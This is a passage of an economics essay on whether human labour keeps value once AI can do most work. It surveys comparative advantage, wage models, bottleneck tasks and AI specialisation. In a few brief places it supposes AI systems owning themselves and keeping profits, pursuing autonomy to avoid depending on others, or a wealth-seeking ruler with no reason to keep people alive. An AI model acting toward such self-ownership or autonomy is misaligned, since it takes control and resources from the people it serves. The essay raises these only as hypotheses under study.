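Low pay matters less if the things people buy get cheaper too. Suppose machines also produce food, at 200 meals an hour. When machine time costs $50 an hour, a meal costs 25 cents, and the inspector's $5 buys 20 meals. When machine time costs $1 an hour, a meal costs half a cent, and her 10 cents still buys 20. If the machines become ten times better at everything, an hour of her work replaces only a hundredth of a machine-hour, but a machine-hour produces 2,000 meals, so she can still buy 20. If they improve faster at cooking than at inspecting, she can buy more. Trammell argues that on the most straightforward models, wages will rise once machines can do everything people can, even as workers' share of total income shrinks.

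Now suppose that each meal also uses 50 cents' worth of land and energy. With machine time at $50, a meal costs 75 cents and an hour's pay buys between six and seven. With machine time at $1, a meal costs 50.5 cents and she has to work more than five hours to buy one, because her wage has fallen with the price of machine time while the price of land and energy has stayed the same.

That price could also go up. Hendrickson's Betty can fall back on her own carrots and bananas if nobody will trade with her, and Adam leaves her plot alone because he is one man with one working day. But suppose she rents her plot, and Adam can make copies of himself. A copy could grow 80 carrots where Betty grows 10, so it could easily outbid her for the land. If Betty *owned* the plot, she could rent it to the copy and make a lot of money from Adam's discovery without working.

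Matthew Barnett makes the general case for worrying about this in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any tasks that people might invent later. He starts with a standard formula for an economy's output:

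output = T × L^a × K^b × W^d

T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and d add up to 1. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more unit of labour would add to output, which is

wage = a × T × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^d

Since a is less than 1, more labour means lower wages if everything else stays the same. AGI that can do any job counts as more labour. For illustration, let a and b each be 0.4 and d be 0.2. If AGI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6 per cent of its old level. If AGI also builds 100 times as much capital, the wage recovers to about 40 per cent. It would recover completely if land grew as much, but land can't grow, so technology would have to become 2.5 times as productive to make up the difference.

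Barnett thinks technology may well keep up with the growing number of AI workers for many years. In the short run, he worries more about factories and roads, since the world's compute doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network that fast. In the long run, he thinks innovation must slow down, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10 to the power 129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, each additional AI worker makes land and energy scarcer, and wages fall.

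In the past, wages stopped falling at subsistence because below that level workers starved and labour became scarcer. An AI worker needs only enough energy to run. If it produces more than a person does for each unit of energy, wages can keep falling past the point where a person can afford food. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are his guesses rather than results of the model, and he has already allowed for laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer human workers. Even if wages fall that far, Barnett thinks people may live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or charity.

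A machine that needs no one to run it affects wages like an extra worker, whether the formula counts it as capital or labour. Some critics object that AI is a machine and therefore capital, and that more capital has always raised wages. But power looms and trains raised wages partly because somebody still had to run them, and the formula reflects this by making capital useless without labour. The critics have a better case when they say that AI will not replace everyone at once. Doctors, for example, need a licence, must make few mistakes and have patients who want to see a person. Such delays make Barnett's earlier date less likely, but they matter less for his later one, which relies on technological progress ending.

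Noah Smith himself makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need. He warns that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people cannot afford fuel or even food. As precedents, he cites the Colorado River, where farming businesses take most of the water and sometimes leave nearby households short, and late nineteenth-century India, where growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. He expects governments to prevent anything similar by taxing AI's owners or restricting AI's use of resources.

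Steve Newman, a software engineer who had disputed the essay in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, pressed Smith on how likely such a shortage is. In a March 2024 email exchange, which Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he asked why a ruler of the planet who cared only about wealth would keep people alive when the food, land and electricity they use could go into building more chip factories. Smith answered that comparative advantage works only if something limits how much compute anyone can build, so that getting rid of people would not simply free up energy for more of it. He didn't know whether such a limit would last. If it didn't, he thought governments could protect jobs by capping the electricity used by data centres, or could nationalise natural resources and share the proceeds.

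Smith and Newman eventually agreed that people will be fine if nature or governments limit AI's growth, or if governments spread the wealth. Otherwise, they thought, large numbers of people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would require AI to replace human skills completely. Newman didn't expect nature to provide a serious limit. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he explained that he had only claimed good jobs were possible, and he recommended legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use. Smith's hopeful headline therefore depends on a condition that Barnett expects to fail in the long run, and the two disagree mainly about whether governments will step in.

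### Horses

Working horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell sharply once tractors and cars spread. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), an essay by the economist Brian Albrecht. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules were left on American farms. The 1960 figure covers only farm animals, but that doesn't explain so large a fall. The sixfold growth in the number of horses during the previous eighty years of steam power would have been a badly misleading guide to their prospects.

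A horse could pull a cart as well in 1960 as in 1920, but Noah Smith argues that its work no longer covered the cost of its keep. Feed had become cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land, and people had more valuable uses for their time than looking after horses. This is an example of the wage ceiling, with the horse's keep in place of a worker's subsistence.

Albrecht argues that people are much harder to replace than horses, which had essentially one job. When machines make something cheaper, customers spend the savings elsewhere, often on services that involve people. Human labour would become worthless only if nothing that anyone buys needed a person at any stage of production. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy and at least 30 per cent of the remaining spending paid for human work, labour would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income.

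That is a small share, but the economy could be much larger. If workers get 60 per cent of income today, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold for 4.5 per cent to come to the same amount. At 10 per cent growth a year, this would take about 27 years. However, the 15 per cent of the economy that AI does not take over is an assumption, and Barnett's AGI would take over everything except what laws or customers reserved for humans. The same total income would also buy a lower standard of living if land had become much more expensive.

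*AGI will not make labor worthless* points to other differences between people and horses. People can use new technology and capital to become more productive, which horses couldn't, and people own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on one another's work. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided how many to breed and what to feed them. People can hold shares and land, claim welfare and vote, which gives them a better chance than horses had. But property and votes would protect people just as well if they had no comparative advantage worth paying for.

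These arguments also depend on people staying in charge. Noah Smith's argument assumes that all the profits from AI go to humans, so one of his remaining worries is that AI systems might come to own themselves. An AI system that kept the profits would not need to spend them on concerts or doctors, and the demand that Albrecht's argument relies on would shrink.

### Ants

People sometimes argue that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), AI researcher Katja Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them for it. She rejects the explanations the comparison suggests, that ants have nothing we want or that we could simply take whatever they have. Ants could do many things that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or moving out of our kitchens,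 and they would be cheap because they eat so little. We can't take most of these services by force, since killing an ant doesn't get the pipe cleaned.

AI systems already use human languages, and humans can remember and keep agreements, so the obstacle that Grace identifies would largely disappear. She doesn't think our ideas would have to be as sophisticated as the AI's, because even a simple deal like "go over there and we won't kill you" would be worth a lot to both ants and people.

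We can't talk to honeybees either, but beekeepers house and protect them, and take honey in return. This suggests that if a creature is useful enough, people find a way to benefit from it without communicating. But the beekeeper sets all the terms, and the bees can't ask to keep more of the honey.

But Grace also notes that ants are good at things people do badly, especially in tiny spaces, whereas AI may at some point be able to do everything humans can. We would then have less to offer AI than ants could offer us. In terms of the wage ceiling, the ratio L(j)/A(j) is well above 1 for an ant inside a pipe but only a tenth for the human inspector. Being able to talk to AI keeps transaction costs down, which makes a small gain easier to collect but no larger.

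### Work without a living

Comparative advantage therefore supports only the weakest sense of "durable", in which some gain from trade exists. Even that gain disappears if machine time becomes so cheap that hiring a person is more trouble than it's worth. Whether humans could live on the gain depends on the price of land and energy, and on who owns them. Ricardo's argument doesn't address the strongest sense, because it compares trade only with self-sufficiency. In his example, Portugal could buy English cloth or make its own, and he didn't consider whether it might prefer to take the cloth by force.

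## Does a more complex economy keep creating work for humans?

The inspector in the last section earned little because a machine was ten times better even at her best task. Her prospects would improve if the economy kept producing new tasks at which people were better than machines, at least for a while. The third premise of the hopeful argument is that growing complexity keeps creating roles that humans can fill, and the history of occupations supports it quite well.

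### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Americans describe their jobs on census forms in their own words, and clerks at the Census Bureau match each description to an index of about 30,000 job titles. When clerks keep seeing a job that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the index to find when each title first appeared. It ignored rewordings, so "software applications developer" did not count as new when "software developer" was already there. Airplane designers entered the index in 1950, mental-health counsellors in 1970, artificial intelligence specialists in 2000 and sommeliers in 2010.

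By one estimate, roughly 60 per cent of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

These figures are approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people have each title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 40 per cent of its workers hold them. They checked this against the complete records of the 1940 census and found that occupations with a larger share of new titles had more people in them, though the number rose less than proportionally. The Bureau also seldom deletes old titles, so the index can't measure how many jobs have disappeared. And many new titles are finer divisions of old work, since restaurants had people who knew about wine long before 2010. This is consistent with the hopeful argument, which predicts a finer division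 of labour.

Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of American patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and what its workers do. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails improves what nail technicians sell, so it counts as "augmentation". A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine does what mail handlers do, so it counts as "automation". New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. Employment grew with augmentation patents and shrank with automation patents. The pattern held when they looked only at changes in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it more likely that the inventions caused it. New titles also appeared more slowly in occupations that lost demand to Chinese imports.

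An economy can therefore grow more complex without creating much work for people, if most of its inventions automate work. The balance may already have shifted that way, since the job-destroying effect of automation patents seems to have grown since 1980 while the job-creating effect of augmentation patents has not. Autor and colleagues warn, however, that their measures are too coarse to be sure. Before 1980, much new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, with low-paid services second, and workers without a degree have mainly got the low-paid work.

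### The race between automation and new tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) sets out the best-known theory of how new work offsets automation. In a simplified version of the model, an economy has 100 tasks, numbered from oldest to newest. Machines do tasks 1 to 40 and people do tasks 41 to 100. If customers spend the same amount on each task, workers receive 60 per cent of income.

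Engineers now automate tasks 41 to 50, and the workers' share drops to 50 per cent. Meanwhile, other inventors create tasks 101 to 110, which replace the obsolete tasks 1 to 10. Machines then do tasks 11 to 50 and people do 51 to 110, so people have as much work as before and their share returns to 60 per cent.

This works only because the model assumes that people start out better than machines at the newest tasks. That was reasonable for most of history, because people could improvise at a new task before anyone had worked out a routine for it or designed a machine to do it.

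The model also has a force that tends to keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. Automation makes labour cheap relative to what it produces, so inventors gain less by automating another task and more by creating new tasks for workers. But in a plain-language brief on the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo caution that nothing guarantees this force is strong enough. If machines become cheap enough relative to wages, the economy ends up automating every task.

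The number of tasks people have depends on how fast new ones appear and how long machines take to learn them. If ten new tasks appear each year and machines take six years to learn each one, people have 60 tasks at any time. If machines learn them in one year, people have ten, and inventors would have to create 60 tasks a year to keep people as busy as before. People also need time to train, and they would have little reason to spend two years learning a task that a machine will take over after one year. If AI could do each new task from the first day, as well as people and more cheaply, people would have none of the new tasks, however complex the economy became.

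Recent experience with programmers shows how short the delay can be. Noah Smith writes in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a Noahpinion post, that companies could judge software engineers in 2025 by how well they wrote code, but in 2026 have to judge them by how well they check and maintain code that AI has written. He expects companies to hire more generalists, who would move from one gap in AI's abilities to the next. New tasks are appearing around AI. Smith quotes a study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026), who found that work on overseeing AI and fitting it into the business was widespread, although earnings and hours had barely changed two years after ChatGPT's launch.

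### Bottleneck tasks

People may not need many tasks if the ones they keep are valuable enough. The economist Michael Kremer named *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. In his model, a product requires several tasks, each done with some quality between 0 and 1, and output is the qualities multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the work that went into all the others.

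Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and AI does nine of them.

| Quality of each AI task | Output if the human task is 0.8 | Output if the human task is 0.9 | Gain from the better human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.310 | 0.349 | 0.039 |
| 0.99 | 0.731 | 0.822 | 0.091 |

When AI improves at its nine tasks, the same improvement in the human's work becomes more than twice as valuable. AI complements her work here, so she should welcome its progress. But if AI then learns to do the tenth task at 0.99 as well, she becomes unnecessary just when her work is most valuable. Output rises to 0.904 without her, and putting her back would lower it to 0.822 even on her better days.

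Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a similar sequence into a model of a whole economy. In the model, each job makes the others more valuable, and computers first take over the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. Wages rise with the economy while computers do only a few jobs. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that a worker whose tasks are partly automated can spend more time on the rest. Suppose a woman does ten tasks, each at a quality of 0.8, and output is the product of those qualities, about 0.107. If a machine takes over five tasks, also at 0.8, she has twice as long for each of the others and can raise their quality to 0.9. Output rises to about 0.193, an increase of 80 per cent, even though the machine is no better at its tasks than she was.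 Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts which only add up the tasks AI can do will tend to exaggerate how many people lose their jobs.

Most production tolerates faults better than a space shuttle does, but slow parts can still hold back fast ones. Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied inventors) and Christopher Tonetti call these slow parts "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and expect them to make AI's effect on growth quite gradual. As an analogy, suppose a traveller covers nine miles by vehicle and one mile on foot, and the vehicle at first goes no faster than a walker.

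| Speed of the vehicle (walking = 1) | Average speed of the journey | Share of the time spent walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| unlimited | 10 | 100% |

If a tenth of a journey must be walked, even the fastest vehicle can't make the whole journey more than ten times faster than walking. In a simple weak-link economy, average speed corresponds to output, and the share of time spent walking corresponds to the share of income paid for the human tasks. As the vehicle gets faster, walking takes up almost all of the travel time, so people end up with almost all the income while doing only a tenth of the tasks. How much each worker gets also depends on competition for those tasks, which may now include everyone who used to do the other nine-tenths.

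Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, describes how labour's share of income could stay fairly stable for a long time even as automation leaves people with fewer kinds of work, because customers spend more and more of their money on what machines can't yet do. He adds that this can last only as long as humans do something better than machines. If a machine learned to cover the last mile as fast as the vehicle, the walkers' share would drop from almost everything to almost nothing.

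### Jobs that are hard to take apart

In the models so far, an employer can give any task to a machine and keep a person for the rest. In practice, the same person often has to do several tasks together. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu (2026) distinguish "weakly bundled" jobs, which an employer can easily split between a worker and an AI system, from "strongly bundled" ones, in which whoever does one part must also do the others. In Noah Smith's summary of their argument on his blog Noahpinion, radiologists still have jobs although AI can do most of the basic reading of scans, because patients need much more from them than that. Smith considers his own work strongly bundled too. AI helps him with research and proofreading, but he doesn't think it can yet write what he wants to say.

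Weakly bundled jobs don't necessarily disappear at once. As long as lower prices bring in many more customers, a firm can automate part of the work and still need as many people for the rest. Employment falls when customers don't want to buy more and the firm uses AI to make the same amount with fewer workers.

Strong bundles therefore protect people only while AI fails at some part of the job, though that may be a long time. If an AI system could do the whole job, a human partner would be unnecessary, and the difficulty of splitting the work would become a reason to leave people out altogether.

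### When AI can do every essential task

Restrepo, who developed the theory of new tasks with Acemoglu, has since worked out what would happen if AI could do all work, given enough compute. He assumes compute grows without limit and divides work into two kinds.

*Bottleneck* work is essential to growth. Output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of this work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping the peace. *Supplementary* work is useful, but output can keep growing while both the amount and the value of this work stay within bounds. He suggests it may include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

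Restrepo finds that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. If AI did some essential tasks and people did others, as Ricardo's theory seems to imply, the human tasks would fall further and further behind because the number of people is limited, and this would limit total output. Moving some compute to the human tasks would then raise output. People can still work alongside AI on bottleneck tasks, but that work no longer depends on them. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a country much larger than its trading partner often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

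If all work is of the bottleneck kind, the economy's output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything that people do, and A is what a unit of compute can produce. Before full automation, compute and labour multiplied each other's value. Now they simply add up. A worker earns A times the compute she saves, which is the wage ceiling of the last section. Supplementary work stays with people only where they earn less than that ceiling.

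Labour's share of income is then at most H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain has, eight billion people are equivalent to between 80,000 and 8 million times today's computing capacity, and labour's share would stay high until compute had grown by roughly that factor. But replacing a person may take less. A pocket calculator does long division with far less processing than a brain uses, and if other work is similar, labour's share would collapse much sooner.

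Workers can still earn a decent income from a shrinking share of a growing economy. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If a competitive economy employs them to do something else, that work must be worth at least as much. This argument fails if the zone has to bid against the AI economy for land or energy. It also doesn't cover individual workers, some of whom may lose a great deal.

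How much workers lose depends partly on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, firms automate gradually, workers move between tasks, and total wages rise during the transition. But if nobody yet knows how to automate a task, firms may automate it very quickly once somebody finds out. The workers who held the last human task in their field then suddenly lose the extra pay they earned for being scarce, like the specialist in the O-ring example.

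Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to an economy in which output would hardly change if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today's economy would collapse.

### Does complexity ever run out?

In *The Complexity Ratchet*, Haldar argues that technology keeps making civilisation more complicated and that this can't be reversed. By his account, spreadsheets made complicated finance so easy that the world needed far more accountants to keep track of it, even though people had feared the software would wipe out the profession. He also doubts that Congress would pass laws thousands of pages long without the word processor.

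Haldar thinks spreadsheets probably multiplied the number of accountants by ten or a hundred, but he gives no source. The United States had roughly a million accountants when the first popular spreadsheet program appeared in 1979, so a hundredfold increase would make more than half of today's American workers accountants. His claim that the number grew is more plausible than his estimate of how much.

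He raises the main objection himself, which is that farming became more complex and productive too, yet the number of farmers fell sharply. He thinks the difference is that people can eat only so much, whereas financial and legal structures can keep getting more complicated as long as somebody benefits. That may be true, but it explains only why there would be more accounting to do. Accountants kept their jobs because spreadsheets only did the arithmetic, and someone still had to judge whether a company's accounts were honest. If AI can make that judgement as well, demand for accounting could grow without limit while the number of accountants fell, as the number of farmers did. Haldar concedes that AI might manage the new complexity itself and thinks it is too early to know.

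The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram offers a deeper reason to think there will always be more to do. Astronomers can use a formula to predict an eclipse centuries ahead, without following the Moon through every orbit in between. Wolfram argues that many systems, even ones with very simple rules, allow no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. He calls this *computational irreducibility*. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) infers that no finite amount of automation can cover everything. Something unforeseen will always happen, and anyone who cares about the result will have to deal with it. For example, when engineers connected the world's computers, they also created the problem of computer security, and with it a new profession.

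Even if Wolfram is right that unforeseen things will always keep happening, people won't necessarily be the ones to deal with them. Computational irreducibility limits human brains as much as computers, and Wolfram holds that brains have no special computational powers. An AI system that works faster than a person may well cope better with unexpected events. Wolfram also admits that people might not care about the computations that remain.

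Wolfram relies more on the argument that somebody must choose what AI does. AI could compute or build infinitely many things, and no amount of compute is enough to try them all. He thinks there is no right answer about which to pursue, and that people can choose based on their own history and values. An AI system has to get its goals from outside. This gives humans a role that more capable AI wouldn't remove, but only while AI remains a tool. Wolfram expects that one day a "civilization of AIs" will have its own history, and that people may no longer be able to describe its activities in terms of goals they recognise. Even before then, choosing goals need not be a job for many people, since a company with ten thousand employees usually has only a few who decide its purpose.

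### Work that people want people to do

Francois thinks that deciding what machines should do could occupy most of the workforce. People might instruct their machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, then come to care much more about other mammals by 2050. Somebody would then have to find out what the machines had been doing to animals, explain it to voters, organise a decision and change the instructions. Francois argues that people can't leave this to the machines, because the machines would still be following the goals of 2035. He expects more such work in societies where everyone has a say.

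Some of that work looks quite easy to automate. An AI system could investigate other machines and explain its findings to voters, probably better than most officials. AI can't hold voters' opinions for them, but voting isn't usually a paid job, so a society that wanted voting to support people would have to decide to pay them for it.

Customers can also create work for humans by preferring to be served by them. Hanson estimates how much difference this might make, using an example in which workers start with 25 per cent of the world's income and the economy doubles every 16 years. If machines can replace people everywhere, the economy doubles every 18 months but wages collapse. If people instead go on spending 5 per cent of income on services that only humans can provide, perhaps for the status of having a human servant, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise almost as fast. Workers'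 share of income falls to a fifth of what it was, but growth at that rate makes up for the loss in a little over five years. A modest preference for human service would therefore make workers much richer, provided that it lasts and that land and energy don't become too expensive.

Restrepo doubts that the taste is as strong as people think. He asks whether someone with anxiety would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew them perfectly, never got tired and had the skill of the world's best therapists. He also thinks parents with a sick child would hardly refuse a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. His examples are convincing where customers want a result, but less so where they are paying for human participation, as at Trammell's concert.

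Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, gives a different reason why some work will stay human. AI learns from records, and no record contains what it is like to be in a situation, such as the moment when a teacher senses that a pupil has stopped listening. Wong believes this will always leave some tasks to people, however cheap compute becomes. Pay for these tasks would rise as other things get cheaper, by the process that Francois describes. This already happens to some extent. Since 1950, the prices of healthcare, education and personal services have risen between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods.

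His main example is IKEA, which introduced a customer-service chatbot in 2021. Within two years it was handling about 47 per cent of enquiries. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design advisers, who brought in about €1.3 billion. This is a good example of new work replacing automated work, but because the chatbot dates from 2021, it is weak evidence about what AI will never do.

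The permanence in Wong's model comes from the overly strong assumption that AI has no access at all to the knowledge people gain from experience. Cameras and microphones can record the faces, voices and posture that give the teacher a sense of the classroom, and an AI system could learn from thousands of lessons which signs come before a pupil gives up. It might teach well without ever knowing what teaching feels like. Wong's case is stronger where customers care about the experience itself, such as when a patient wants to talk to someone who has had the same illness. Even this demand would shrink if AI systems, rather than people, kept the profits from AI.

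## Can AI automate the complexity away?

Haldar conceded that AI might manage the economy's new complexity itself. That would falsify the hopeful argument's fourth premise, that AI does not absorb the roles that complexity creates. But this objection conflates three outcomes that would each leave humans with something different.

Suppose a family wants to add a floor to its house. Today the family needs an architect, a structural engineer, a surveyor and a builder, who brings in plumbers and electricians.

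*Specialisation could shrink.* One AI system might draw a building's plans, check the beams and estimate the cost as a single job. A builder with such a system could do without the architect, the engineer and the surveyor. The remaining human work would go to generalists who need fewer partners.

*Complexity could move inside one AI system or firm.* A large company might run hundreds of programs, one for drains, another for roof timbers. The work would be just as finely divided, but the family would deal only with the company, and independent engineers would have nobody to sell to. Humans would remain as customers, owners, and perhaps on-site workers following the company's instructions.

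*Specialisation could deepen, but only among AIs.* Thousands of AI firms might trade with one another, including one that worked only on drains in clay soil. People could live on income from what they owned, or from work that customers want a person to do.

Humans can therefore lose their roles without the economy becoming any simpler, so evidence of growing complexity does little to support the fourth premise.

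### Three specialists or a hundred

In the earlier example of Becker and Murphy's model, the best number of specialists was 25. AI assistants could raise that number by reducing the coordination costs, λ, if they schedule meetings, translate jargon and catch mistakes when work passes from one person to another. They could also lower it by reducing a, the strength of the gain from specialising, if they let an architect do an engineer's calculations reasonably well.

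| Case | a | λ | Best number of specialists | What a member loses by working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 64% |
| Coordination costs halve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 81% |
| Gain from specialising weakens | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 11% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9 | 26% |

When both happen in this example, the weaker gain from specialising has the larger effect. Coordination costs would have to fall by nearly four-fifths to bring the team back to 25.

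In the formula, the team of three has a net output of only about 10 per worker instead of 25, because the formula holds general productivity, A, at 10. AI that could stand in for an engineer would presumably raise A too, so people could need one another less and still produce more. If A rose to 40, the best team size would go back up to about 22. But if each hour lost in meetings also meant four times as much lost output, the best size would stay at 3. Better AI could therefore raise or lower the number of specialists, and the direction may well differ between trades.

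### An experiment at Procter & Gamble

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, measured how much a second specialist adds with and without AI. They ran a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day developing ideas for real product problems. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI assistant. Each pair combined a commercial specialist with a technical one from research and development.

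The scores below show how far the average quality of each group's proposals exceeded that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0 | 0.37 |
| Working in a pair | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Without AI, adding a partner from the other department improved proposals by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to lift a middling proposal above about 59 per cent of those from people working alone without AI. Giving AI to one person working alone improved proposals by 0.37, enough to lift a middling one above about 64 per cent, so one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a partner to someone who already had AI improved proposals by only 0.02.

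The divide between the departments also largely disappeared. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both produced balanced proposals when they used it. Human partners still mattered for the best work, since pairs of people using AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth.

This is good evidence that AI can weaken the gain from specialising, at least for a day of developing ideas. Turning an idea into a product takes much longer and draws on skills that the experiment didn't test. The participants also all had professional experience, which may have helped them recognise bad suggestions. And the experiment measured how much people with AI still need one another, rather than how much AI needs people.

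### One system with many trades

Jones's burden of knowledge and Hidalgo's personbyte both start from the limits on what one person can learn. Someone who read for eight hours every day for 60 years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 2.6 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 4,000 times as much text. Reading is not the same as mastering a trade, and language models make mistakes that no qualified engineer would make. But an AI model does not have to give up law to learn medicine, as a person does because careers are short.

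Copying also removes the need to train each new specialist from scratch. Training a second surgeon takes more than a decade, whereas running a second copy of an AI model takes only compute. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) add in *Organizing Intelligence* that one copy can pass its complete working state to another, including an entire codebase and every intermediate step of a calculation. A person who hands over a project has to summarise it, and some of what she knows gets lost.

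*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* takes this reasoning further, arguing that humans need markets, institutions and culture to coordinate their efforts because they can't merge into one big human. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, might combine into one big transformer. As the title suggests, the parts of a single mind can divide work without paying one another. The complexity would then still exist, but inside a system that didn't need to trade for it.

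There is also a statistical case for one general model, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues set out before arguing against it. It relies on Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more quantities from noisy data, a method that uses all the data together can have a lower total error on average than estimating each quantity separately, even if the quantities are unrelated. The highest and lowest estimates are usually partly due to chance, and pulling all the estimates slightly towards a common value removes some of that error. Recommendation systems benefit in a similar way when they predict one customer's tastes partly from those of similar customers.

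### Why AI systems might still specialise

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the statistical argument is only about information and leaves out the cost of computing. Suppose a general model costs 10 pence to answer a question about drains and a small specialised model costs 1 penny. If the small model costs £50,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 556,000 questions. With fewer questions than that, the general model is cheaper. Smith's rule about the Highland nailer therefore applies to software too, which implies that AI specialists will multiply as demand for AI grows.

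Access to different data is another reason for AI systems to differ. A hospital may not be allowed to share its patients' records, so a model trained there would have information that other models lack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that pooling data makes it easier to identify the people in it and to corrupt the model by adding false records. However, they accept that being general may benefit a system that seeks autonomy and resilience, even though others may not want to depend on it. An AI system with its own goals might therefore accept the disadvantages of being a generalist to avoid relying on anyone else.

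Artis and colleagues make the broadest case for specialisation. They arrange all possible tasks around a circle. Each agent has a fixed amount of skill, which it can concentrate around one point or spread over many. Each agent also adds to the output of those it is linked to. A computer then adjusts the position and breadth of every agent's skills until their combined output matches demand as closely as possible. The agents end up as specialists, as varied as demand allows.

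The fixed amount of skill is important because it means an agent can broaden its skills only by getting worse at each task. This is a fair description of compute, but a poor one of knowledge that a model can store once and reuse. Artis and colleagues also argue that even a system that could in principle learn any task will be better at some than at others. That is plausible, but such unevenness would not favour humans.

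Some AI agents already specialise without human partners. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes an artificial market built by researchers there, in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually specialise, and the researchers have used the market for problems in mathematics, finance and hardware design. This fits the hopeful argument that trade makes specialists valuable to one another, but all the traders are AI.

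An economy of this kind could in principle run without human customers. In his Slate Star Codex blog post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could keep trading indefinitely, even if no one else wanted steel or robots. Alexander thinks this is unlikely to happen on purpose, because the first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and human investors own shares somewhere along the chain. He worries more about gradual drift. If each company's aims differ slightly from its customer's, a company a hundred steps from any human could be doing something that no human wants.

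But human demand protects people as customers and owners, and someone can be a rich customer without working. In *What remains scarce after AGI?*, Patel asks why anyone would involve humans in an economy where machines build factories and do research, unless they cared about human involvement for its own sake. Imas, his interviewee, expects some customers to care, as at Trammell's concert.

### Knowledge on the spot

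An AI system that knows every trade may still not know that a particular lorry is about to drive home half empty. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on such "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it would be out of date by the time it reached a planner.

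Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions, and that prices can coordinate those decisions. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. If his argument also applies to AI, almost everyone knows something that a central AI system needs and can't get for itself, which would give the system a strong reason to keep dealing with people.

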